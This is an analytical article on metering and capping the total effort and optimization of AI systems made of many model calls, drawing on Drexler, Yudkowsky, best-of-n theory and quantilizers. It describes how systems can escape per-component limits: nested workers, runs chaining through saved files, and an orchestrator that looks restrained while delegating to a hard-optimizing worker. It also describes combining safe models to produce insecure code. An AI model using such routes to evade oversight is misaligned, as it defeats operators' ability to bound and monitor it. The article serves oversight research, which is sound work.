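# Measuring and limiting the total optimization of a system built from many AI calls

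## Bounded AI services and the need for a total

Many AI products carry out a single request by calling a language model many times. A program sends the model some text and uses the response to determine what to send next. It may run several such exchanges at once, alongside web searches, database queries and ordinary code. Together, the model calls, tools and programs that carry out one request form a composite system.

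Developers usually limit the individual parts of a composite system, for example by capping the length of a response or the number of steps one component may take. The people who pay for the system, or are responsible for what it does, need to know how much computation, money and time the whole system used for a request. They may also want a limit on that total, enforced while the parts are still running.

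For engineers this is largely a matter of accounting. It also bears on an older question in AI safety about whether people can build very capable AI from limited parts and have the limits still hold for the whole system.

### Drexler's idea of an AI service

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that researchers had relied too heavily on picturing advanced AI as a single agent that pursues goals in the world. He proposed looking instead at services, which are tasks that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. Services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". LessWrong's wiki entry *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service by the same three bounds and contrasts it with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

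Drexler's standard example of a bounded task is machine translation. The system takes in a sentence, returns it in another language, and is done. Deep knowledge of history or chemistry might improve the translation, but it would not make the task any longer. A system told to make as much money as possible never finishes, and more computing power, more resources and its own continued operation would all help it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for the tendency of very different goals to favour the same subgoals. Drexler accepts that this applies to goals of indefinite scope, but argues that pursuing such subgoals would only waste resources on a bounded task.

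Bounding a task's results does not bound the resources used to achieve them, so resources need a separate bound. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery, even though the result would be a single game.

Drexler also argues that stronger optimization can make a system safer, because a system tuned hard for one task loses the capacity for others, much as a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers. For this to hold, he says, the objective must be bounded in space, time and scope, and it must penalize resource consumption and side effects. Somebody therefore has to know what the system consumes, which is easy enough for a single translation.

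### Services that employ other services

Drexler expects complex services to be built by combining more specialized ones, some of which only coordinate the others. A high-level service then serves its own client and is itself a client of many narrower services. In his sketch of an engineering design system, for example, one component talks with the user, another turns the conversation into technical specifications, and a core process repeatedly proposes, simulates and scores designs. Drexler does not specify how many rounds this loop runs.

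Drexler wrote before products built on large language models became common, and his examples are mostly translation, vision and driving. *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, his later retrospective, restates the view with such models in mind. It emphasizes compositions of AI systems, which he thinks people can best understand through their structure, their relationships and the services they provide.

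A call is one request to a model together with the model's response. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or fragments of longer ones, and providers commonly charge by the token. An orchestrator is the component that splits up a task, and a worker is a component that does one part of it. Both make calls, and both can be quite simple programs. The root request is the outside instruction that starts a whole set of calls. It may come from a person, a timer or another company's software.

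Suppose a company's lawyer asks an AI product to compare eight supplier contracts and list the clauses that conflict. The orchestrator makes 5 calls in sequence to plan the work. It then starts 8 workers in parallel, one for each contract, and each worker makes 12 calls in sequence. Once all eight have finished, the orchestrator makes 5 more calls to merge their findings. Each call takes one minute and uses 30,000 tokens, counting what the model reads and writes. Real calls vary a great deal in size, but treating them as equal keeps the arithmetic simple.

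| Part of the system | Calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator, planning | 5 | 150,000 |
| Eight workers, 12 calls each | 96 | 2,880,000 |
| Orchestrator, merging | 5 | 150,000 |
| Whole system | 106 | 3,180,000 |

Each worker reports 12 calls and 360,000 tokens. The orchestrator reports 10 calls and 300,000 tokens if it counts only its own calls. These figures are all correct, and the largest is about 11% of the total.

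### Why the limits do not carry over

If the developer of this product limits each call to 30,000 tokens and each worker to 12 calls, a system that makes *n* calls uses at most 30,000 × *n* tokens. The worker limit caps how many calls each worker can add to *n*, but nothing caps *n* itself.

Neither the number of workers nor the number of rounds is limited. With 80 contracts, the same product may start 80 workers, which brings the total to 970 calls and 29.1 million tokens, while each worker still reports 360,000 tokens. If the merging step rejects the results as inadequate and the orchestrator sends new workers to all of the original eight contracts, each repeat adds 96 calls and 2.88 million tokens.

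How outputs feed one another is harder to foresee. A worker may report that its contract depends on a second document. The orchestrator starts a worker for that document, and that worker's report names two more. The number of calls now depends on the contents of documents the developer has never seen. All this assumes the components report their own usage correctly, and the gap widens when they leave out failed or repeated calls.

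*Reframing Superintelligence* contains two arguments that someone could use to dismiss this problem, though it does not spell out the problem itself. One is that coordination is also a bounded service. Drexler holds that choosing systems for a job, supplying them with resources and monitoring their quality are all tasks of limited scope and duration. Someone could conclude that if the orchestrator is bounded, the whole system must be bounded too.

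Whether a limit on the orchestrator bounds the whole system depends on what the limit covers. A limit of ten calls on the orchestrator's own work still lets it start 8 workers or 80. A limit on everything it sets in motion does bound the whole system, but that is already an aggregate limit, meaning one ceiling on the summed effort (the tokens, compute, money and time spent pursuing a result) of all calls under a root request. So limiting the orchestrator is enough only if the system already has an aggregate limit.

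The other argument is economic. Drexler says competitive systems have to deliver results at reasonable cost and speed, so the pressure to optimize will tend to eliminate work that does not serve the task. That tendency is plausible, but cost pressure acts only on costs that somebody can see, and a developer who looks at one worker at a time sees 360,000 tokens rather than the system's total. The pressure also acts mostly on averages, so a system that loops for hours in one run out of 10,000 but otherwise behaves well can still look economical.

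Drexler points out that controls on information at the boundary of a component have effects throughout a system, because a component cannot pass on information it does not have. If no component can access the payroll or infer its contents from what it can access, the system as a whole cannot leak it. Limits on spending do not work this way, because a hundred components can each stay within a limit and together spend a hundred times that amount.

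Drexler grants that combinations of services could produce complex agent behaviour, up to that of a single general agent, and that coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour nobody intended. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also expects human organizations, or AI agents, to pursue open-ended goals by using bounded services.

### Three jobs for a total

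People want a total for different reasons, and a meter that serves one of them may serve another badly.

The most familiar use of a total is to control spending. The total includes every charge, even for failed calls or work that wasn't useful. It often covers a month of spending by one customer or department, so it spans many root requests. Small errors are tolerable, since going 2% over a budget costs roughly 2% more than planned.

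Keeping a task within scope requires a total for each root request and some idea of what that kind of task normally takes. If comparing eight contracts usually takes about 3 million tokens, a run that has reached 12 million has probably become stuck or taken on work that nobody asked for. A ceiling can stop it there, even if the company could easily afford to let it continue. The quantity being limited need not follow market prices either. Drexler similarly points out that developers of AI systems can weight the cost of computation to shape what a system does, whatever its price. An operator might likewise limit calls or minutes while tokens are cheap.

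A ceiling on effort limits scope only roughly, however, because a system can go outside its task with very little effort. It can email a confidential contract to the wrong person in a single call. Drexler suggests monitoring which services a system uses. A system that organizes food production has good reason to use services for preparing and delivering food, but a request to a service for synthesizing neurotoxins might trigger a warning, even though the request would add little to the token count.

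Detecting open-ended behaviour is the hardest of these tasks, and the one closest to Drexler's concerns. He describes a system with access to the internet, including other AI services, and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in share prices and then cause one by manipulating news or crashing a power grid. Many of the services it used could be ordinary ones that each finish a task and stop, so the open-ended behaviour would be visible only in the system as a whole.

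For detection, how the total changes over time matters more than its size. A bounded task stops using resources once it delivers its result. Warning signs include calls that continue after the answer has been delivered, new subtasks that appear as fast as old ones finish, and resource use that grows to fill whatever budget is available. None of these proves that a task is unbounded, and a hard research question could produce the last two for legitimate reasons.

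A ceiling that serves the other jobs well can make this one harder. If the operator stops every run at 4 million tokens, the record of a run that would have finished at 4.1 million looks much like the record of one that would never have finished. A process can also spread itself over many root requests, each of which looks modest, by scheduling a new one whenever the last one ends. To catch this, the operator has to link related root requests and watch their combined total over weeks, which a limit on single tasks does not require.

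### The procedure

Building a total takes five steps. The order matters, because mistakes in the early steps pass into the later ones.

1. Choose the quantity. Money suits a bill, while tokens, calls or minutes may suit a limit on scope. All of these measure effort. None directly measures optimization power, which is how unlikely an outcome at least this good would have been without the system.

2. Trace every call to its root request. The usual way is to give the lawyer's question an identifier and pass it along to each call that the question causes. If one of the eight workers drops the identifier, its 12 calls vanish from the sum, and the system appears to have used 2.82 million tokens.

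3. Add up the usage in a single unit, counting each call once. Suppose the orchestrator's log already includes what its workers used. Adding the workers' own logs to it would turn 106 calls into 202.

4. Enforce the limit while calls are running. The check has to come before a call starts, since nobody can take back tokens after the model has used them. Parallel work complicates this: eight workers may check at the same moment, each find room for one more call, and all go ahead.

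5. Test whether the limit holds. Set it well below what the task needs, add workers, make some calls fail, and see whether new calls really stop. Then compare the meter's total with the usage for which the provider billed.

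## Optimization achieved and effort spent

Tokens, calls, money and minutes measure what a system puts into a task. People who cap them often hope also to limit how strongly the system can steer events towards a particular result. Researchers have tried to measure that steering directly, and their attempts show how much one can learn about it from a token count.

### Optimization power in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed judging an optimizer by how small a target it hits. He ranks every possible outcome from worst to best, then considers the probability that an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have occurred without an optimizer. He takes the logarithm of that probability because the raw numbers become unmanageable. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts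 to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

optimization power = −log₂ (default probability of doing at least as well)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Oldenziel, 2023) uses the second-best of eight outcomes as an example. If all eight are equally likely by default, the default probability of doing at least that well is 2/8, or 1/4, because two outcomes are at least as good as the second-best. The optimization power is therefore 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and the worst would score zero because every outcome is at least as good.

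The default distribution gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some standard action. When an action could lead to several outcomes, its expected optimization power is the average of the outcomes' bits, weighted by the probability of each outcome given that action.

### Objections to the measure

The measure needs a preference ordering, and an observer can always invent one afterwards. Any particular string of 30 coin flips has about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, so whichever string comes up scores 30 bits for anyone who wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky proposes using some of the evidence to infer what the optimizer prefers and the rest to test the inference. An assumed preference is worthwhile only if it improves predictions enough to outweigh the complexity it adds. Operators should fix the ordering before the run starts so that it can't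 be chosen to fit the result.

The default distribution causes more trouble. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that choosing it is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the default has to reflect the surroundings, and working out its probabilities is most of explaining why one task is harder than another. Earlier in the discussion, another commenter had answered a related objection to using prior probabilities. He wrote that the measure depends on beliefs by design, since it quantifies how surprised someone would be if they thought no optimizer was present.

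That reply is coherent, but the operator must still choose a default. For the product from the previous section, which compares supplier contracts, the default could be a page of random characters or a single unreviewed draft from the same model. Any readable report scores thousands of bits against random characters, while even a carefully chosen one might score three or four against a single draft. The single draft is a far more informative default because it isolates what the system adds to the model.

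Other critics objected that the measure ignores how hard a result was to reach. In one commenter's example, pressing one button brings about the best possible world and pressing another delivers a taco, so the two results score very differently even though they take the same effort. An early commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that the formula leaves out both the number of trials and how many of them had to run one after another.

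Yudkowsky responded that effort is a separate matter because it depends on who is searching. A problem that defeats one mind may be trivial for another. This seems right, but it means that neither the bits of optimization nor the effort can be inferred from the other. It is also unclear where to start counting effort. Yudkowsky notes that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did their optimization once, while the program has to optimize every game afresh. Training a language model also happens once, and a measurement that starts at the root request will leave it out.

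Dividing the bits of optimization achieved by the resources spent gives a measure of efficiency. Yudkowsky discussed efficiency in a follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008), where a commenter objected that something is a resource only if spending it means giving up something else. If so, what counts as effort depends on the goal. For example, one operator may give up nothing by using an idle machine overnight, while another may give up a great deal.

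### Repairs that use utilities

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, so unlike a preference ordering, it shows how much better one outcome is than another. MacDermott and Oldenziel hoped to build a measure that used those numbers, but ran into two difficulties.

The first is scale. A utility function has no natural unit or zero point, so doubling every utility or adding ten to each leaves the preferences unchanged. John Wentworth had found a way to translate utilities into probabilities, so that maximizing utility is equivalent to minimizing a quantity measured in bits. MacDermott and Oldenziel worked through his construction and found that an action's extra bits equal its extra utility, so doubling the scale also doubles the bits.

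Their own repair avoids this by measuring every utility from the worst outcome. It asks what share of the default expected utility above that minimum comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 5 and 10. The best contributes 10 of the 15 units, or two thirds, which gives 0.58 bits. Now add an outcome with a utility of −1,000 that can never happen. The best outcome's share falls to about one third, and the same achievement scores 1.58 bits. (MacDermott and Oldenziel write that a made-up outcome can drive the measure arbitrarily low. With these numbers it drives it up, to almost exactly what the plain ordering gives. Either way, an impossible event changes the answer.)

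The two later turned their requirements into formal conditions. The measure should vary smoothly, not depend on the scale or zero point of the utilities, be zero when expected utility stays the same, rise whenever expected utility rises, and average properly over uncertain outcomes. They proved that any measure meeting all these conditions is just expected utility on some chosen scale, so it is hard to see what a separate concept of optimization would add.

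Yudkowsky's measure fails several of the conditions. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action with equal chances of the best and worst outcomes has an expected utility of only 2, yet scores 0.79 bits on average. Researcher Scott Garrabrant avoids this by proposing to measure the smallest change to the default distribution that would give at least as much expected utility as the action. His measure doesn't meet the last condition, so it assigns no bits to single outcomes, and it still requires both a utility function and a default distribution.

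### Measuring goal-directedness instead

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a related measure based on a system's behaviour rather than its results. This measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better an observer can predict the system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. The observer can assume any level of competence at pursuing the goal, and the measure uses the level that predicts best.

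In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%, and the average natural logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual moves is −0.50. Giving each direction a probability of 50% yields −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm equivalent of a bit, and equals 1.44 bits). A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

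The measure is attractive because rescaling the utilities doesn't affect it and because it is zero for any goal that the system's decisions cannot influence. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as predictable. A mouse that ponders for an hour scores the same as one that moves at once. Calculating the measure requires a causal model of the situation with a list of available options at each decision. MacDermott and colleagues demonstrate the measure in small experiments, but for a system whose decisions are pages of free text, writing such a list would itself be a research project.

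### Selection bits

Many composite systems contain a simple form of optimization that an operator can see. One component, the generator, writes several candidates for the same task. Another, the scorer, rates them, and the system keeps the highest-rated one. Engineers call this best-of-*n* sampling, where *n* is the number of candidates.

Suppose the generator drafts eight reports. Before anyone scores them, each is equally likely to be the best, so keeping the best one takes log₂ 8 = 3 selection bits. In general, keeping the best of *n* candidates takes log₂ *n* selection bits. This is Yudkowsky's measure applied to the batch instead of the space of all outcomes.

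Neither the generator nor the scorer accounts for these bits by itself. Any draft the generator produces is as likely to be the worst of the eight as the best, and the scorer only returns eight numbers. A line of ordinary code then selects the draft with the highest number, so testing the two components separately would not reveal this selection.

Selection bits also limit how much more likely selection can make any feature of the output, good or bad. If a single draft has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a particular clause, the chance that at least one of eight drafts contains it is at most eight in a million. Choosing among the eight therefore cannot make the clause more than eight times as likely, however the drafts are scored.

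### Two other figures for the same choice

One can compare the winning draft with everything the generator might have written, instead of with the other seven drafts. The default is a single draft from the same generator. For each draft, let *U* be the probability that a fresh one would do at least as well. If ties are impossible, *U* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and −ln *U* has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The winner is the draft with the largest −ln *U*.

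The average of that largest value is the harmonic number *H*ₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The largest value is like the time until the last of *n* light bulbs fails, if each bulb lasts a year on average and fails at random without ageing. The first failure comes after 1/*n* years on average, the next takes another 1/(*n* − 1), and so on until the last bulb, which takes a full year more. Dividing *H*ₙ by ln 2 converts it to bits, so the expected optimization power with eight drafts is 3.9 bits.

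Part of this is due to luck. By the same formula, a single draft with no selection has an expected optimization power of 1.4 bits, because a random draft is better than some of the others that could have been produced.

The remaining figure, KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, measures how far selection moves the system's output away from the generator's unaided output. It is the logarithm of how much more likely selection makes each outcome, averaged over the outcomes the system produces with selection. In best-of-eight, a draft at the very top of the generator's range becomes almost eight times as likely, and one in the middle becomes one-sixteenth as likely. The usual formula for the average is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats, which for eight drafts is 1.2 nats, or 1.7 bits.

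One choice among eight candidates gives 3 selection bits, 3.9 bits of expected optimization power and 1.7 bits of KL divergence. For large batches, expected optimization power is about 0.8 bits above the selection bits, and KL divergence is about 1.4 bits below them. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses the same reduction to exponential distributions to bound a family of divergences for best-of-*n*. These include the Rényi divergences, which have an adjustable parameter called the order. At order 1 the bound is the KL formula, and as the order increases the bound rises towards ln *n*, which is the selection bits expressed in nats.

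*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when the generator is very unlikely to produce the same output twice in a batch. For instance, if no single output has a probability above one in a million, as is easily true of long reports, the error for eight candidates is at most about 0.0001 nats.

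Short answers are often identical. Beirami and colleagues consider a generator with only two possible outputs, each equally likely. Selection can at most turn an even chance into a certainty, which is 1 bit, however many candidates the generator produces. But the formula and the selection bits both grow without limit as candidates are added. Beirami and colleagues also tested a small language model on the question "What is the capital of France?" and found that the formula was already quite inaccurate at around 20 candidates. An operator who counts selection bits should therefore count only distinct candidates, so that eight copies of "Paris" count as one.

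KL divergence is also a weak measure for comparing systems. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared best-of-*n* with reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself to earn higher scores, and found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for a similar improvement. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also describes reinforcement learning's KL distance as much higher than that of best-of-*n*. Gao and colleagues explain that a model can drift in directions unrelated to its score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. They conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

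### Equal effort, unequal selection

Suppose the contract report has six parts, covering payment, liability and so on, and the system may generate 48 candidates in total. It could write 48 complete reports and keep the best, which gives log₂ 48, or 5.6 selection bits. Or it could write eight versions of each part, score the parts separately, and combine the best version of each. That is six choices of 3 bits each, or 18 selection bits.

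The second design gains so much because eight versions of six parts can combine into 8⁶, or 262,144, different reports. The system picks one of these combinations by choosing each part separately, without writing most of them out. Choosing once among complete reports would require 262,144 of them to reach 18 selection bits. The difference is even larger in tokens, since a complete report is about six times as long as one part.

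However, these 262,144 combinations all come from the same 48 pieces, so they are less varied than 262,144 independently written reports. The other two figures reflect this. The KL divergence of the six-stage design is about 1.7 bits per stage, or 10.4 bits in total. A single choice among about 3,700 reports would produce the same divergence.

Optimization power depends on how the scores of the parts combine. If they are independent, follow the same bell curve and add up to the score of the whole report, the assembled report typically scores about 3.5 standard deviations above average. Roughly one complete report in 4,000 would score that high by default, so the optimization power is about 12 bits.

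| Design | Candidates | Selection bits | Expected optimization power (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice among 8 | 8 | 3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| One choice among 48 | 48 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Six choices among 8 | 48 | 18 | about 12 | 10.4 |
| One choice among 262,144 | 262,144 | 18 | 18.8 | 16.6 |

On every measure, the six-stage design achieves about two to three times as much optimization as a single batch with the same number of candidates. The largest batch that Gao and colleagues tried had 60,000 candidates and achieved 15.9 selection bits, which is less than the six-stage design achieves with 48 candidates.

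Selection can also happen in stages within a single response. In blockwise best-of-*n*, the system generates several versions of the next stretch of text, keeps the best, and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally achieves trade-offs between score and KL divergence similar to those of best-of-*n* on whole responses, with a tenth as many candidates per choice. This saving is large, but much smaller than one would predict from the selection bits alone.

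Effort and optimization also grow at different rates. Doubling a single batch from 48 candidates to 96 doubles the effort and adds one selection bit. Doubling the number of eight-candidate stages from six to twelve also doubles the effort, but adds 18 selection bits.

### When stages add

Adding up the six stages was legitimate because the parts were independent. For less tidy systems, the chain rule for KL divergence shows what one may add:

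KL of the whole sequence = sum over stages of the average KL of each stage, given the stages before it

Each term compares what the system does at one stage with what the generator would have done from the same starting point without selection, averaged over the starting points the system actually reaches. These terms always add up exactly to the total. Beirami and colleagues use this rule to show that the KL divergence of blockwise best-of-*n* is at most the average number of blocks times the formula for a single choice.

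When later parts depend on earlier ones, nobody can measure a stage's contribution in isolation. If the system's choice of opening leaves only one sensible way to write the next part, the eight versions of that part will be nearly identical. Choosing among them then contributes almost nothing, even though a simple count records 3 selection bits.

The sum also covers the full record of choices, but the final output may reflect only some of them. If the last step rewrites the whole report and ignores most of what came before, much of the earlier selection is lost. As long as this step would treat unselected material the same way, it can lower the KL divergence but cannot raise it.

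Suppose eight workers, running in parallel, each draft eight complete reports and submit their best, and the orchestrator keeps the best of those. The system has chosen one report out of 64, which is 6 bits, 3 from the worker whose report was kept and 3 from the orchestrator. Adding 3 bits for each of the eight workers and 3 for the orchestrator would give 27, which is too high because the other seven workers' choices did not shape the result. Their tokens still cost money, so the total for effort has to include them.

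Yudkowsky's measure has no comparable rule for adding stages. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that a preference ordering alone lets us pick out a particular step, such as the best, worst or median, but gives us no way to sum results over time.

### What an operator can compute

Yudkowsky offered exact optimization power as an ideal for comparison and did not expect anyone to calculate it for most real problems. An operator would need a ranking of every outcome the system might bring about and the probability of each outcome without the system. Neither exists for a system that sends emails and edits files. Calculating KL divergence requires either the generator's probabilities or a process simple enough for the formula to apply.

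Calculating selection bits requires only a record of how many distinct candidates the system considered at each choice and which choices shaped the final output. A system that generates and scores candidates explicitly can keep such a record.

Optimization can also be measured in systems that retry until a result passes a test. If attempts are independent, each passes with probability *w*, and all passing results count equally, then the optimization power of a passing result is −log₂ *w* bits. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence equals this quantity and can be estimated from the number of attempts alone. For a run that passes on attempt *M*, the estimate in nats is the harmonic number for *M* − 1, averaged over many runs. A pass on the first attempt counts as zero, and a pass on the eighth counts as 2.6 nats, or 3.7 bits. The system needs 1/*w* attempts on average, so each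 additional bit doubles the average number of attempts. The estimate is invalid if the model reads the error message from one attempt before making the next, as coding systems commonly allow, because the attempts are not independent.

Even an exact count of selection bits measures only selection for high scores, which may not reflect true quality. Gao and colleagues used a large scoring model in place of human judges, trained smaller models to imitate it, and optimized responses against the smaller models. As the optimization grew stronger, the large model's scores first rose and later fell. In the simplest case, the score is true quality plus random error, and optimization raises each in proportion to its variance. If the variances are equal, only half of the apparent gain is real. Proposals for mild optimization aim to reduce this problem by stopping short of the top-scoring candidate.

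The more serious gap is that much of a system's optimization involves no visible choice. A model may consider and reject 20 approaches within one call, but the log will contain only one response. A worker may improve a draft by revising it five times in response to criticism, without producing a batch of alternatives to count. A capable model may also write a better report on its first attempt than a weak one does in 48 attempts.

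Operators therefore measure effort instead. Every call uses tokens and takes time, whether the model selects, revises or only writes, and the provider already counts the tokens. A ceiling on effort restricts explicit selection, but only loosely. With 48 candidates, a system that picks at random achieves no selection bits, one that makes a single choice among all 48 achieves 5.6, and one that makes 16 choices among three candidates each achieves 25.4, the most that 48 candidates allow. Operators have to measure how much results improve with additional effort for each kind of task, using curves of success against tokens.

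## Why component figures can understate the whole

Most of the records used to count a composite system's effort come from individual components, and each covers only that component's own calls. The count can therefore miss much of what the system does, even when every component reports accurately.

### Workers that start other workers

In the contract example the orchestrator starts all eight workers itself, so an operator can easily list them. This becomes harder if workers can start other workers. Suppose the developer lets every component start up to eight workers and allows three levels of workers. The orchestrator can start 8, those 8 can start 64, and those 64 can start 512, for a total of 584. At 12 calls each, they would make 7,008 calls and use about 210 million tokens.

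Every worker still reports 12 calls, 360,000 tokens and at most eight new workers, all within its limits. To see the whole tree, the operator needs a record of which component started each worker. A running count of active workers gives an earlier warning, but it doesn't show which request each worker belongs to.

### Runs that repeat and runs that continue

If the company schedules the same comparison every night, each run uses 3.18 million tokens and looks normal, but a year of runs uses about 1.16 billion. Small risks also accumulate. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending a contract to the wrong person, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in a year is about 31%. No single run's log contains these yearly figures, so the operator has to identify what started the runs, in this case the schedule, and label every run with it.

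Saved files let one run continue another's work. Suppose the operator stops each run at 1 million tokens, but runs can save files in a shared folder. A run near its limit writes down its progress, and the next run reads the notes and continues. After ten runs, the system has done a 10-million-token job under a 1-million-token limit, and each run's log started counting from zero. A record of which run wrote each file, and which runs later read it, would link the runs.

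How to count the earlier work is less clear. A run may use very few tokens and still produce an excellent report because it read a file that took 5 million tokens to write. Adding those tokens to the total of every run that reads the file would count them many times over. It seems better to count them once, in the run that used them, and to keep a link from each later run to that one so that people can look up what a result depended on.

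### Choosing which component does what

Tests of the separate components don't reveal a system's selection among finished drafts. A system can also select among models, giving each part of a task to the model that suits it best.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied how safety tests of individual models can understate what those models can do together. They paired capable models that refuse harmful requests with weaker models that usually comply but often lack the skill to succeed. One experiment used 300 test cases in which the task was to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in about 43% of cases, while neither succeeded in more than about 3% alone.

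The improvement came from combining models with different strengths, not simply from splitting the task into steps. When Jones and colleagues had either of these two models carry out all the steps alone, the success rate stayed at about 3% or below.

Other pairs gained much less. Mixtral 8x7B, another of the weaker models, succeeded about 25% of the time alone and 31% with its best partner. The exact rates are uncertain because one language model wrote the test questions and another judged the answers. Jones and colleagues argue that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for these weaknesses to overturn the general result, which seems reasonable. The models they used are now several generations old. In the study, replacing either model in a pair with a stronger one usually raised the pair's success rate.

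The experiment measured success rather than effort, so it doesn't show how much token counts for single components understate the whole system's effort. It does show that testing components separately can miss what they can do together. The capable model received a harmless request and gave a harmless answer, and its provider's log would contain only that exchange. To detect the combination, an observer would also need a record of where the answer went next. When the two models belong to different providers, probably only the user has that record.

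### Work on someone else's meter

A tool may itself be a composite system. Suppose a worker sends a question to an outside legal research service and receives a 2,000-token answer. The worker's log contains one request, but the service may have made 200 model calls to produce the answer. If the company pays a flat subscription, the bill won't show them either. Token counts can also miss work done by ordinary programs. A model can write a simulation in one call and start it on the company's own computers, where it runs all night without using any tokens.

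Some suppliers report their usage, which an operator can add to the total. For the others, an operator can record every request that leaves the system, how long the reply took and how much processor time its own machines used. These figures don't convert directly into tokens, but a service that takes 40 minutes to return one paragraph has probably done more work than a simple lookup requires.

### Whether restraint carries over

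In the discussion so far, components have done only what their developers expected. Work on mild optimization raises a different concern, that a component with modest aims may hand its task to something whose aims are not modest.

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without trying to make every possible improvement. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a system that is asked to paint one car pink, does so, and stops. Two simple ways of getting this behaviour do not guarantee it.

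A developer could give a system full marks for painting one car pink and no extra credit for painting more. But if the system maximizes its expected marks, it can still raise its chance of having succeeded, say from 99.9% to 99.99%, by painting more cars in case something went wrong with the first. There may always be another way to become slightly more certain, so it never has a reason to stop.

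The developer could instead have the system accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. A system that settles for a good enough result is a satisficer. It can stop early but doesn't have to, because a plan with a 99.999999% chance of success also passes. One such plan is to build a second system that maximizes. *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, an early essay on the problem, describes a machine that needs only to be 90% sure it has made ten paperclips. The machine could also meet that standard by turning itself into a maximizer.

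The same thing could happen in the contract example. Suppose the orchestrator must produce a report that scores at least 95 out of 100. It could satisfy this requirement by writing a decent report itself, or by starting a worker and telling it to get the highest possible score by any available means. If it chooses the worker, its own log contains only one short call, so the orchestrator appears restrained.

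Arbital argues that building a hard optimizer should not count as mild optimization, however little effort it takes to build. On this view, the measured total should include the optimization power of any subsidiary optimizers that a system deliberately creates. An aggregate limit applies this principle to effort by counting the worker's calls and the orchestrator's against the same root request. But such a limit would miss a worker that optimizes hard with very few tokens.

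The argument shows that a satisficer could build a maximizer, but not that satisficers usually would. That depends on how the system chooses among acceptable plans. Delegation is a worry mainly because it is often the easiest plan to find. Arbital compares this to a clever person who gets lazy and builds a machine to do the work. According to Arbital, the problem would be hard to reproduce with the machine learning of its time. Today's orchestrators routinely start workers, so easy delegation already happens, though most of it involves nothing like an unrestrained maximizer.

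### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a partial remedy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) summarizes her proposal. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted process, such as a person doing the job. It ranks the actions by expected outcome, keeps a top fraction, such as the top 10%, and picks one of those at random, weighted by base probability.

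The randomness limits the damage. *q* stands for the fraction from which the quantilizer picks, so *q* is 0.1 here. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as under the base distribution, which gives:

expected cost with the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the base distribution

Picking from the top 10% can raise the expected cost at most tenfold, and picking from the top 1% at most a hundredfold. These limits hold for any cost that is never negative, including costs nobody thought to measure. The two settings allow log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 and log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of optimization.

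*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected it. But a search for the apple that scores highest on a flawed test could return the rotten one every time.

In principle, a quantilizer can also address the delegation problem, because it will rarely hand the job to a maximizer if that action is rare under the base distribution. But delegation is common in a composite system. If the trusted process starts a hard-optimizing worker in 5% of cases, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% may do so in up to half of cases. The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trusted one should come from.

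MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers can behave poorly in repeated games. If one apple in 1,000 is rotten, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% picks a rotten one at most 1% of the time. Over 100 independent picks, its chance of getting at least one rotten apple may reach 63%, compared with about 10% for someone picking at random from all the apples. The expected number of rotten apples is still at most ten times the number from random picking, so the bound holds when each step does separate harm.

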